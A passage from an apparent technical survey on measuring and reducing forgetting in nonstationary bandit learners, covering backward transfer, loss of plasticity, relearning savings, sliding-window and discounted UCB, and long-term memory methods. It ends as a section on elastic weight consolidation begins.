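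A regular schedule lets the learner predict the next switch. *Recurrent Neural-Linear Posterior Sampling for Nonstationary Contextual Bandits* (2020) found that recurrent networks, which carry information from one trial to the next, clearly outperformed every other method on a problem whose rewards rotated 120 times per run. The paper attributes their advantage to prediction. Random visit lengths prevent a learner from predicting a switch by counting trials, and with three or more contexts, a random order also prevents it from knowing which context comes next.

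Each pull of a worse arm adds the reward gap to the regret. In the averaged calculation, the changeover takes 22 trials for any gap, so halving the gap halves the regret. This makes regret hard to compare between tasks with different gaps. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which trained recurrent networks on many bandits, also counts how often the learner pulls a worse arm, a measure that doesn't scale with the gap. With random rewards, a larger gap makes hidden switches easier to notice. With *RoMeRL*'s probabilities of 95% and 5%, the old arm is 19 times as likely to fail after a switch as before it, compared with four times in the worked example.

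The window W should be just long enough to cover the slowest learner's changeover. With W = 10, the learner with one table would appear to have a regret of 6 per revisit and the one with two tables 3, a twofold difference instead of a fourfold one. A very long window adds regret unrelated to the switch. A learner that picks an arm at random on 10% of trials pulls the wrong arm on about 5% of them, which adds a regret of 3 per 100 trials, as much as the learner with two tables incurs in recognising a context. An alternative measure, which the survey lists beside regret, is recovery time, the number of trials before rewards return to near their best level.

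Finally, the experimenter must decide how many runs to average, each with its own random seed. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. The *RoMeRL* experiment used 500 runs, a number that requires little compute for a learner that stores two arms but a lot for a large network. Giving every learner the same switch times and the same rewards for each arm makes comparisons less noisy. The survey also recommends reporting how results vary across schedules, since one sequence of contexts may favor one learner.

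### Backward transfer

The standard accuracy measure of forgetting comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. After K tasks, backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the network finished learning it:

backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ from i = 1 to K − 1 of [R(K, i) − R(i, i)]

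A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means that later tasks improved earlier ones.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, as total regret can. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, a method that limits how much important weights can change had an average accuracy of 55% and a backward transfer of −0.19. A set of small networks, one per task, had nearly the same average, 56%, but a backward transfer of zero. The first method had learned more than the small networks but lost much of it. When an ordinary network made five passes instead of one, its average accuracy fell from 53% to 43%, but its backward transfer fell much further, from −0.08 to −0.40.

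Measuring backward transfer requires the experimenter to stop training and test the network on each old task. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents this way on four simulated parking tasks, training them on each for 500,000 steps and tracking their success rate on all four throughout. These tests show when an agent loses a skill, even if the task never comes back during training. Regret in a bandit shows the loss only when the old context returns, but it also measures how much reward the agent misses because of it, including while it relearns.

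Backward transfer and post-switch regret can disagree when the context is hidden. Suppose an experimenter freezes the learner with two tables at the end of a B block and tests it in A without telling it about the change. It still uses its table for B and chooses arm 2 every time, so its accuracy in A drops from 100% to 0% and its backward transfer is −1. The learner with one table gets the same score. Yet the learner with two tables needs five trials to recover and the learner with one needs 22, a difference that post-switch regret detects. Backward transfer therefore can't distinguish a strategy the learner has lost from one it has kept but isn't using.

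Both measures miss forgetting that doesn't yet affect choices, as when the learner with cues for A and B is just below its overlap threshold of 0.618. Detecting it requires looking at the values themselves, for example by recording the gap between the two arms at the start of each visit.

### What published experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have trained an ordinary neural network, with no protection against forgetting, on a recurring bandit schedule and reported its regret on each visit to a context. Several come close. In *Astrocytes as a mechanism for meta-plasticity and contextually-guided network function*, Gong, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2023) trained networks on bandits with fluctuating contexts. Networks that included slowly changing units modelled on astrocytes, a type of brain cell, learned far more reliably than networks without them. The paper reported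 cumulative regret, which does not show how much of the advantage came from remembering old contexts. The 2020 study of recurrent networks also included bandits whose rewards flipped, but it reported each method's average regret at the end of the run.

*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (2021) also reports regret peaks like those in *Deep Neural Linear Bandits*, and a version designed to preserve old information greatly reduced them. The task never changed, though, so there were no revisits to compare.

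The clearest per-visit results come from learners that are not neural networks. Naghdi and Baheri (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits*, studied linear models that estimate each arm's reward from ten input numbers. In one experiment, the rewards of five arms followed a repeating 200-trial cycle for ten cycles. A method that reused data from the same point in earlier cycles had a regret of about 70 in the first cycle and about 4 in the tenth. Methods without this memory levelled off at 30 to 35 per cycle. Forgetting doesn't explain all of these results, since one of the methods kept all its data but did poorly by averaging over conflicting phases of the cycle.

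In a second experiment, the rewards switched abruptly between three recurring sets. A method that stored a separate model for each set and reloaded it when the set returned had a total regret of 57.6, compared with 140.6 for the best alternative, which started over every 400 trials. The first method typically detected a switch in fewer than 15 trials. Its regret per visit dropped sharply when a set returned, as in the worked example with two tables.

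## Is high regret after a switch always forgetting?

High regret after a switch shows that a learner is choosing the wrong arm, but not why. It may have forgotten the right strategy, which better memory would fix. Better memory would not fix the other possible causes. The learner may have failed to notice the switch, or it may try the other arm too rarely to find out that this arm is now better. Its estimates may also rest on so much old data that new rewards barely change them, or its network may have lost the ability to learn.

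### Regret without forgetting

The learner with a separate table for each context lost 3 in regret on every revisit, although it remembered both strategies perfectly. This regret is higher when contexts are harder to tell apart. If the arms give a reward 60% and 40% of the time instead of 80% and 20%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before it. Reaching the same 64-fold odds then takes about 51 trials instead of five. Each trial adds only 0.2 to the regret, but the total is about 10. By the same average calculation, the one-table learner still switches arms after 22 trials and loses 4.4, so it does better than the separate-table learner even though it forgets.

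Exploring too little can cause even more regret. Suppose arm 2 failed every time the learner tried it in context A, so its stored value is 0. In B, arm 1's value stays above 0, so a learner that always picks the arm with the higher value never returns to arm 2. A learner that picks at random on 2% of trials tries arm 2 on 1% of them, and has a 37% chance of never trying it in a 100-trial block. If that happens, its regret for the block is 60, even on a first visit to B, when it has no strategy for B to forget.

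A learner can also have high regret after a switch because it remembers too much. Suppose it estimates each arm's value by averaging all the rewards it has ever received from that arm. After 100 pulls in A, arm 1's average is 0.8, and it takes another 100 pulls in B to bring it down to 0.5. After 1,000 pulls in A, it takes another 1,000. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, seven pulls in B are enough. A network that trains on random samples from a store of all its past data has the same problem, because old rewards count as much as new ones.

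### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. Each test used the task that the network had just learned, so forgetting cannot explain the decline.

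In a second experiment, the team taught a network 100 image classes, five at a time, while continuing to train it on the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was ahead at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished with 5% lower accuracy. Many of its units had become almost permanently inactive, and the rest had become less varied. Performance can also decline without a change of task. A simulated ant learning to walk under constant conditions improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode.

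Su, Dai and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits*, argue that the same thing happens to bandit algorithms that recommend products by grouping similar users and training neural networks to predict what they will like. When the researchers added noise to the users' features every 200 rounds, regret grew almost in a straight line instead of levelling off. The final layer's weights changed by about the same amount with the noise as without it, which they took as a sign that the networks had become rigid. This evidence is indirect, because a learner that explored too little could produce a similar regret curve.

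Their remedy, called selective reinitialisation, replaces the units that contribute least. Each hidden unit has a utility score u, which the algorithm updates every time it trains the network:

u ← βu + (1 − β) × |activation| × (sum of the absolute values of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. A unit scores highly if it is active and has strong connections to the next layer. Occasionally, the algorithm resets the lowest-scoring unit among those it has not reset recently. It gives the unit new random incoming weights so that it can learn a new feature, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new feature does not disturb the network's predictions at first. Resets become more frequent when prediction errors build up.

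Su and colleagues added these resets to four algorithms and tested them on six sets of recommendation data. In each of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm chose among ten items, only one of which gave a reward. Average regret per round fell in all 24 comparisons, by 2% to 13%. The largest drop was from 0.308 to 0.269, on data from Facebook. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.9. The resets were rare, occurring in 2.6% to 7.2% of rounds on the one dataset where the team counted them.

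The same resets can erase an old strategy. With β at 0.9, the best setting, the score of a unit that falls silent drops to 1% of its earlier value within 44 updates. If a network uses some units only for context A, those units are silent during a long stay in B, so they become the first candidates for replacement. Replacing them sets their outgoing weights to zero, which removes their contribution to the strategy for A.

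The theory behind the method has the same limitation. Su and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than about √(TS) over T rounds with S changes, but the proof relies on resets that return each network to near a random starting point after every change. A network in that state can learn quickly, but it has no strategy left for a context that returns. The experiments did not measure this loss because none of their schedules brought back an earlier context.

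### What relearning speed shows

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced savings as a measure of memory in 1885, after finding that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them. Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, trace its use in neural networks to Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. In 1986, the pair corrupted the weights of a trained network and found that retraining it was more efficient than the original training.

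The two-arm learner with cues for A and B shows how savings arise. Suppose the overlap κ is 0.8 and the learner trains both arms fully on every visit. When it first reaches B, its value for arm 1 is 0.44 too high and its value for arm 2 is 0.64 too low. Correcting these errors creates errors κ times as large in A. Correcting those when A returns creates errors in B κ² times as large as the originals. The second visit to B therefore starts with 64% of the first visit's errors, and the third with 41%.

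| Visit to B | Arm 1 at the start | Arm 2 at the start | Preferred arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.640 | 0.160 | Arm 1 (wrong) |
| Second | 0.482 | 0.390 | Arm 1 (wrong) |
| Third | 0.380 | 0.538 | Arm 2 (right) |

At the start of the second visit, the learner still chooses the wrong arm every time, so its choices show no memory of B. But the gap it has to overcome has shrunk from 0.48 to 0.09. With κ = 1 the errors never shrink, and the learner has no savings however often B returns.

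A network can relearn old material quickly without any savings, so its relearning speed has to be compared with how fast it learns material it has never seen. In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment and then trained the network on the "ones" sums again, together with new "threes" sums. The score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes through the sums. But the network learned the threes about as quickly for the first five passes, and did better on the ones only later. Over 25 passes it made significantly fewer errors on the ones, so there were savings, though much smaller than the initial rise suggests.

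Recent experiments with stricter comparisons also find modest savings. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, a network's accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it scored on scrambled audio. Yet the network later relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than one that had only learned French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a network that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from having learned German specifically. The trace was mainly in the network's lowest layers, and the advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced those layers with a French-only network's.

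Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested a small language model on invented facts, such as which element belongs to an imaginary place. Some versions of the model learned the fact, some saw the same words without it, and some learned a wrong answer. All then trained on thousands of other facts. Zhou tested relearning 100 steps into this training, when the forgetting was deepest. The versions that had learned the fact relearned it with about 18% fewer updates than a new fact required. Those that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage, so practice with the question alone does not seem to explain the saving. However, the forgetting was only partial, and the saving was less than one update out of about four.

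Savings of this size would reduce a bandit learner's regret only slightly. If regret fell in proportion to training steps, relearning in 14% to 18% fewer steps would give a ratio of later to first regret of 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.23 for the learner with two tables. Savings show that a trace of the old strategy survived, but the learner still has to relearn most of it.

Savings can grow with repetition, as they do in the two-arm learner. Mayo and colleagues trained a large image-recognition network on two alternating tasks, each of which involved sorting pictures into five classes. The network recovered much faster after a switch than it had first learned, and recovery became faster with practice. But accuracy still dropped after every switch, long after the network had become good at both tasks. The researchers compared this drop to the task-switching cost in people, who are slower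 on the first trial after changing tasks. The network was always given the current task's identity, so the drop was not a failure to detect the switch. Clearing the optimiser's momentum at each switch reduced the drop.

### Controls that separate the causes

The most direct test for forgetting is to probe the learner on the old context, with learning turned off, just before the switch back. The experimenter records which arm the learner would choose and the value it gives each arm, then resumes the run with every weight unchanged. The probe needs a baseline from the end of the previous visit, because a learner that never found the best arm cannot have forgotten it. As with backward transfer, the experimenter must also tell a learner with separate strategies for each context which context it is in.

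The timing of a probe matters because forgetting can reverse before the old context returns. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 100 documents in a fixed, repeating order. On the second pass, the loss on the first document rose until about the 60th document and then fell. The model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten before it was trained on the first document again. It did not recover this way when the order was random. A probe halfway through a regular cycle would therefore overstate the learner's loss when the context returns.

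Signalling the context, for example with a light, shows whether a learner has lost its strategy or is slow to recognise the context, provided that it has trained with the signal from the beginning. It cannot use an unfamiliar signal to identify the context.

Forced exploration makes the learner pull every arm a few times after a switch, whatever its estimates. In the two-arm task, after five pulls of each arm, the better arm has produced more rewards 97% of the time. These ten trials add 3 to regret, so the comparison should start after them. Dohare and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, an algorithm's ability to learn is mixed up with its ability to collect informative data. Giving every learner the same forced trials helps separate the two.

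Comparing the long-trained network with a fresh one tests for loss of plasticity. The fresh network should have the same design and exploration rule, and should first train on the context just before the switch, so that both networks have an old preference to overcome. Both then switch to a context that is new to them. If the fresh network learns faster, the longer training has reduced the old network's ability to learn.

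Finally, the experimenter can compare how fast a network relearns a task with how fast it first learned it. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* reports that a resistor network's loss on a first task rose from 0.092 to 0.343 after training on a second task, and fell to 0.119 after retraining. The recovery shows that the network could still learn, but only comparing the two speeds could show whether it had kept a trace of the first task.

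Each cause predicts a different pattern of results:

| Cause of regret | Probe before the switch back | Signalled context | Forced exploration | New context, against a fresh network | Relearning, against first learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Wrong arm, though right at the end of the last visit | Little change | Little change | Equally fast | Equally fast, or faster with savings |
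| Unnoticed switch | Right arm, once told the context | Regret almost disappears | Small fall, from extra evidence | Equally fast | Much faster |
| Too little exploration | Wrong arm, as at the end of the last visit | Little change | Regret falls sharply | Equally slow | Equally slow |
| Too much old data | The arm that the pooled data favour | Little change, unless the learner sorts its data by context | Little change | Slower | Slower as data build up |
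| Loss of plasticity | Right or wrong | Little change | Little change | Slower | Slower over time |

Too much old data and loss of plasticity give similar results on most of these tests. To tell them apart, the experimenter can delete the stored data and keep the weights. Learning should speed up if old data was the problem, and stay slow if the network has lost plasticity.

Several of these effects can also occur at once and cancel out. If long training has slowed all of a network's learning but savings have sped up its relearning of A, the network may take as long to learn A when it returns as it did the first time. Introducing a new context late in the run separates the two effects. Savings are how much faster the network relearns A than it learns the new context, and loss of plasticity is how much more slowly it learns the new context than a fresh network does.

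## When does remembering an old context pay off?

Many algorithms for changing bandit tasks discard old data because outdated rewards would bias their estimates. They adapt to any switch fairly quickly, but they incur as much regret when an old context returns as when a new one appears. Keeping the old data can reduce this regret. The size of the reduction depends on the number of arms, on what the learner observes, and on whether the learner can tell which data belong to which context.

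### Discarding old data on purpose

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analysed two algorithms that discard old data. Both build on the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, in which the learner scores each arm and pulls the one with the highest score. The score is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often, so rarely tried arms get extra chances.

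Sliding-window UCB calculates the score from the last τ trials only. For rewards between 0 and 1, the score of arm a on trial t is

score(a) = average reward from a in the window + √(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / N_a)

The constant ξ sets how much the learner explores. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) defines N_a as the number of times the learner pulled a within the window. After each trial, the newest reward enters the window and the oldest drops out.

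Discounted UCB, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006, makes old rewards fade gradually. The learner keeps a reward total R_a and a count N_a for each arm. On every trial it multiplies all of these by a number γ slightly below 1, then updates the arm it pulled:

R_a ← γR_a + reward, N_a ← γN_a + 1 (the arm it pulled)

R_a ← γR_a, N_a ← γN_a (every other arm)

An arm's average is R_a / N_a, and its bonus grows as N_a shrinks.

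A restarting learner follows the simplest rule. Every τ trials, it deletes everything it has learned and starts over. It can also restart whenever a change detector signals a switch.

All three rules make the learner go back to arms it has abandoned. If it hasn't pulled an arm for τ trials, for example, the arm's count in the window is zero and its bonus is infinite, so the learner has to try it again.

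Garivier and Moulines prove a limit on how often the sliding-window learner pulls an arm while another arm is better. If the run has T trials divided into S stretches with constant rewards, the expected number of such pulls is at most

C × (T ln τ)/τ + (S − 1)τ + ln²τ

where C depends on how much worse the arm is. The term (T ln τ)/τ is the cost of repeatedly checking arms whose old results have left the window. The term (S − 1)τ allows up to τ wrong choices after each switch, while rewards from before the switch remain in the window. The limit is the same whether the switch leads to a new context or an old one.

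The best window length balances these two drawbacks. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest τ = 2√(T ln T / (S − 1)). With T = 100,000 trials and S = 100 stretches, the window is about 216 trials, while the average stretch lasts 1,000. So if a context is absent for one average stretch, its rewards leave the window long before it returns. Their suggested discount for the same run is γ ≈ 0.992, which reduces the weight of a reward from 1,000 trials ago to about 0.0004.

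Keeping all the data can be even worse. In one of their simulations, arm 1 gave a reward 50% of the time throughout 10,000 trials, and arm 2 did so 30% of the time. Arm 3 gave a reward 40% of the time, except between trials 3,000 and 5,000, when the rate was 90%. Ordinary UCB, which keeps all its data, switched to arm 3 quickly but took a very long time to return to arm 1. Its estimate of arm 1 was still correct, but its average for arm 3 included so many old rewards that it fell very slowly. The discounted and sliding-window learners both adapted much faster. Old data therefore help only if the learner can separate data from different contexts.

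Even a learner with perfect memory needs to explore. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a learner has regret R in an unchanging task, there are tasks with temporary changes in which its regret is at least proportional to T/R. A learner that almost never tries an inferior arm will not notice when that arm becomes the best. In the two-arm task, each switch also makes the current arm worse, so the learner can notice the change without trying the other arm.

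### Paying once for each strategy

The theory of long-term memory began with prediction with expert advice, an easier problem than a bandit. On each trial, K experts make forecasts, and the learner combines them using a weight for each expert. It then finds out how wrong every expert was, including those it ignored. The best expert changes from time to time, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best sequence of experts.

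After each trial, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An expert that does badly for a long time ends up with almost no weight, and the learner would take a long time to trust it again. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved this by mixing in a little of the starting weights on every trial:

new weights = (1 − α) × current weights + α × starting weights

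Every expert has a starting weight of 1/K. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) compares this step to a weak restart. The step helps all experts equally, including those that have never done well.

Yoav Freund then asked whether a learner could do better when the best expert keeps changing but always comes from a small group. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, showed that it could. Their learner mixes in its own past weights instead of its starting weights. In the simplest version, it uses the average of all its past weights:

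new weights = (1 − α) × current weights + α × average of past weights

Suppose there are 1,000 experts, the mixing rate α is 0.01, and expert 1 held nearly all the weight for half of the past trials. Mixing in the starting weights gives expert 1 a weight of at least 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, while mixing in the past weights gives it at least about 0.005. If the learning rate η is 0.5 and expert 1's loss is now 0.6 lower than the current leader's on each trial, its weight relative to the leader's grows by a factor of e^0.3 per trial. Starting from these minimum weights, expert 1 catches up in about 18 trials with the past weights and 38 with the starting weights. With only two experts, both methods give it at least about 0.005, so remembering the past weights doesn't speed up its recovery.

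Bousquet and Warmuth also tried giving recent weights a larger share than older ones. This version has a better guarantee, but the learner has to store all its past weights or a compressed approximation of them. The simple average takes no more space than one set of weights.

Luo and colleagues compare regret guarantees for learners with and without long-term memory. Suppose the benchmark sequence has S stretches over T rounds, but only n distinct best experts out of K. Ignoring constant factors, regret without memory is at most √(T(S ln T + S ln K)), because the learner may have to search all K experts after every switch. With memory, the bound is √(T(S ln T + n ln K)), because the learner searches all K experts only once for each distinct best expert.

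To see how much this saves, take T = 100,000 trials, K = 1,000 experts, S = 100 stretches and n = 5 distinct best experts. Luo and colleagues also work out the regret of learners that know more in advance:

| Learner | Limit on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | √(T(S ln T + S ln K)) | 13,600 |
| Long-term memory | √(T(S ln T + n ln K)) | 10,900 |
| Knows when the switches happen | √(TS ln K) | 8,300 |
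| Also knows which stretches share a best expert | √(Tn ln K) | 1,900 |

Memory lowers the limit by only 20% for a learner that doesn't know when the switches happen. It reduces the term for searching for experts from S ln K = 691 to n ln K = 35, but the term for not knowing the switch times stays at S ln T = 1,151. For a learner that knows the switch times, remembering which stretches match lowers the limit from 8,300 to 1,900. Memory therefore helps much more when a signal identifies the context than when the context is hidden.

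The constant factors in the guarantee could erase a gain of 20%. Bousquet and Warmuth count the bits needed to describe the best sequence of experts. In the example, naming one of 1,000 experts for each of the 100 stretches takes about 997 bits. Choosing a group of five and then naming one of the five for each stretch takes 275 bits, 722 fewer. Describing when the switches happen takes about 1,130 bits. Their guarantee for the learner with memory counts those bits twice, which adds more than the memory saves.

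Contexts can also recur across several tasks. Herbster, Pasteris and Tse (2020), in *Online Multitask Learning with Long-Term Memory*, give the example of a team of drones clearing toxic waste from one site. Each drone has its own stream of data, but what one drone learns about a type of ground may help another that reaches it later. Their learner chooses from K possible prediction rules, of which the tasks use only n. With s tasks and k switches in total, its regret is at most about

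√(T(n ln(K/n) + s ln n + k ln((T − s)/k)))

With ten tasks, 99 switches, and the same T, K and n as before, finding the five useful rules and choosing one to start each task contributes 43 to the sum in the outer brackets. A learner that searched all 1,000 rules at every switch and at the start of every task would contribute about 753. Herbster and colleagues compare long-term memory in this setting to the problem of catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. Their learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, but a bandit learner does not.

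### A confidence score for each action

Luo and colleagues achieve long-term memory by combining standard algorithms that have none. A main algorithm gives each action i a weight w(i), which reflects how good the action is when it is in use. For each action, a separate small algorithm sets a confidence score z(i) between 0 and 1, which reflects whether the action suits the present. Each trial then has four steps:

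1. The learner picks action i with probability proportional to z(i) × w(i).
2. It sees every action's loss and calculates r(i), the amount by which action i would have beaten its own average choice.
3. It gives the main algorithm a loss of −z(i) × r(i) for each action.
4. It gives each small algorithm a loss of 0 for the option "off" and 5η − r(i) for the option "on". The score z(i) is the probability of "on".

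The memory comes from step 3. When an action's score is near zero, the main algorithm receives a loss near zero for that action, so the action's weight barely changes however badly it performs. Suppose two actions each have a weight of 0.49 and the other 998 share the remaining 0.02. If the first action's score is 0.95, the second's is 0.05 and the others are low, the learner picks the first action about 95% of the time. After a switch, the two scores can swap while both weights stay near 0.49, and the learner then picks the second action about 95% of the time.

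This arrangement also splits the regret bound into two parts. The main algorithm has to find each good action among the K actions only once, which gives the term n ln K. The small algorithms handle the switches, and each chooses between only two options, so the regret they add per switch depends on ln T and not on K.

### What changes when the learner sees only one reward

A bandit learner cannot carry out step 2 directly, because it sees only the loss of the arm it pulled. The usual solution is to estimate every arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing the pulled arm, and counting the other arms' losses as zero. This estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot. If an arm's loss is always 0.5 and the learner pulls it with 1% probability on each trial, the estimate is 50 when the learner pulls that arm and 0 otherwise.

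The variation multiplies the regret limits by about √K. Without memory, the limit becomes √(TK(S ln T + S ln K)), and extending the older memory methods to bandits gives √(TK(S ln T + n ln K)). In the example with 1,000 arms, these come to about 429,000 and 344,000. Memory still lowers the limit by 20%, but neither limit guarantees anything, because a learner that can lose at most 1 per trial can never have a regret above 100,000 over 100,000 trials.

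Sparse losses, where only a few arms have a non-zero loss on each trial, make a bandit easier when the best arm is fixed. But Luo and colleagues prove that when the best arm changes, any learner's worst-case regret is still at least proportional to √(TKS), even if only two arms have non-zero losses on each trial. Their proof uses tasks that lead the learner to concentrate on one good arm and miss a better one that appears later. These tasks have as many distinct best arms as the number of stretches or arms allows, so remembering old ones would help little.

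Memory can still help when the losses are sparse and the same few arms keep returning. Luo and colleagues adapted their confidence scores to bandits by adding some random exploration and by not letting any score fall below a minimum. When n and the number of non-zero losses per trial are small constants, the regret is at most about

S^(1/3) T^(2/3) + K³ ln T

This improves on the limit without memory when K is between (T/S)^(1/3) and (TS)^(1/5). For T = 100,000 and S = 100, that range is only about 10 to 25 arms, and the omitted constants and logarithms narrow it further. The range widens with longer runs, and in some cases only the guarantee with memory grows more slowly than T. Luo and colleagues leave open how much better a bandit learner could do.

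*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as √(KTS), apart from logarithmic factors, for every number of stretches S at once, so the learner doesn't need to know the number of switches in advance. The result holds when the environment fixes all the losses before the run begins. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do this if the environment can react to the learner's choices.

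Zhang's main learner starts with a low learning rate, which suits a task with few switches. Many small test learners run on intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 trials and so on, to check whether some single arm would have done better. When the test learners outperform the main learner by enough, the algorithm doubles the main learner's rate and resets its probabilities to be equal for all arms. The reset erases what the main learner had learned about earlier contexts. The regret limit doesn't depend on how many distinct arms are best, so it is the same whether a switch returns to an old arm or moves to a new one. The limit also includes a factor of (ln T)⁴, which is about 17,600 for 100,000 trials, so it describes how regret grows in very long runs but gives no useful figure for a run of ordinary length.

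### Data stored under the wrong context

The learner with two tables of values took five trials to recognise each context, and during those trials it would be updating the wrong table. The earlier calculation left this out by assuming that the tables stayed accurate. If the learner pulls arm 1 five times after context B arrives and records the rewards in the table for A, arm 1's value in that table falls from 0.8 to about 0.55. This is still well above arm 2's 0.2, so the learner starts with the right arm when A returns. But if recognition takes 22 trials, the value falls to 0.26, leaving almost no preference for arm 1.

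*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies this kind of contamination in a simpler problem without arms. On each trial, the learner predicts the average of a noisy signal, and this average jumps between n recurring values at unknown times. The learner's regret is the sum of its prediction errors. A learner that is told when the jumps happen but starts afresh after each one has a regret of about σ√(ST), where σ measures the noise. A learner that is also told which value has returned, and reuses all its old data on that value, has a regret of about σ√(nT).

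Detecting the jumps adds regret. Gafni and colleagues prove that a learner that isn't told when the jumps happen must lose at least about (σ²/Δ) × S ln(T/S), where Δ is the smallest difference between two values. Take a signal that alternates between 0.8 and 0.2, with σ = 0.5, T = 100,000 trials and S = 100 jumps. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,580 without reuse and 220 with perfect reuse, and detecting the jumps adds about 290, so reuse is clearly worthwhile. The saving shrinks as jumps become more frequent, and once there are many more than √T jumps (316 here), no learner that has to detect them can match the growth rate of perfect reuse.

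The algorithm divides the past into blocks wherever it detects a jump, and reuses a block only if its average is close to that of the current data. It also limits each block's total influence on later predictions, because even a slightly contaminated block can do a lot of harm if the learner keeps reusing it. In simulations with clean blocks, more reuse always lowered regret. With contaminated blocks, regret fell at first and then rose as the learner reused more, and the best amount of reuse was smaller when contamination was worse.

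Another simulation used four recurring values, and the number of jumps grew with the square root of the run's length. Making the run ten times longer multiplied regret by about 5.3 without reuse, 3.5 with the algorithm and 3.1 with perfect reuse. The algorithm also did better than three alternatives on recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. Gafni and colleagues have not extended the algorithm to bandits, where contaminated data would also affect which arms the learner tries.

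### An experiment with three recurring contexts

The most direct comparison between remembering an old context and discarding it is Naghdi and Baheri's experiment with three recurring contexts, whose two best results appeared earlier. It had five arms and 2,000 trials, and each method ran with ten random seeds. Every method used Thompson sampling, in which the learner keeps a posterior for each arm, a probability distribution over the weights that might link the inputs to the arm's rewards. On each trial, the learner samples one set of weights from each posterior and pulls the arm whose weights predict the highest reward.

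The methods differed only in what they did with old data:

| Method | Treatment of old data | Regret (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored posteriors | Keeps a separate posterior for each context | 57.6 ± 4.7 |
| Restarts | Deletes everything every 400 trials | 140.6 ± 9.6 |
| Sliding window | Keeps the last 200 trials | 319.6 ± 45.7 |
| Discounting | Multiplies old weights by 0.995 per trial | 377.8 ± 58.1 |
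| No adaptation | Keeps everything in one posterior | 477.1 ± 65.9 |

When prediction errors build up, the method with stored posteriors reloads the posterior of the context that best explains the recent rewards, or creates a new context if none fits well enough. The sliding window and discounting mix data from different contexts for many trials after a switch. With a discount of 0.995, a reward from 200 trials ago still has 37% of its original weight. Restarts did better because they remove all the old data at once, and some happened to fall close to a switch.

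The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from memory. The method with stored posteriors also had a change detector, which the other four lacked. Including a learner that detected each switch and then started afresh would have separated the two effects. But the stored-posterior method's regret fell on revisits, which suggests that memory contributed substantially.

The setting also favoured memory. The tasks were synthetic, the rewards were a linear function of the inputs, and every learner used a linear model of the same form. Each context came back with exactly the same rewards as before. Each stored posterior has its own parameters, so training in one context can overwrite another only when the detector assigns data to the wrong context. In a neural network whose contexts share weights, training in one context can overwrite what the network learned in another even when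 the detector makes no mistakes.

In another of Naghdi and Baheri's experiments, the rewards drifted steadily and no context ever returned. The ranking of the methods that discard data changed completely, with the sliding window now having the lowest regret, at 51.0, and restarts the highest, at 393.6. Naghdi and Baheri's own method had a regret of 43.8, but it estimated the drift and adjusted old rewards to match the present instead of reloading a stored context. In a shorter test, turning off this adjustment while keeping the same amount of old data raised regret from about 38 to 101. This was the highest regret of any method in the test, including a sliding window that kept about a fifth as much data.

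## Can protecting important weights prevent forgetting?

When contexts share weights, one way to try to preserve an old strategy is to limit how far later training moves the weights that strategy depends on. This requires no stored data and no separate network for each context. It can work well when the network's input reveals which context is active, but it cannot work when the context is hidden, and it can even raise regret.

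### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It has three steps:

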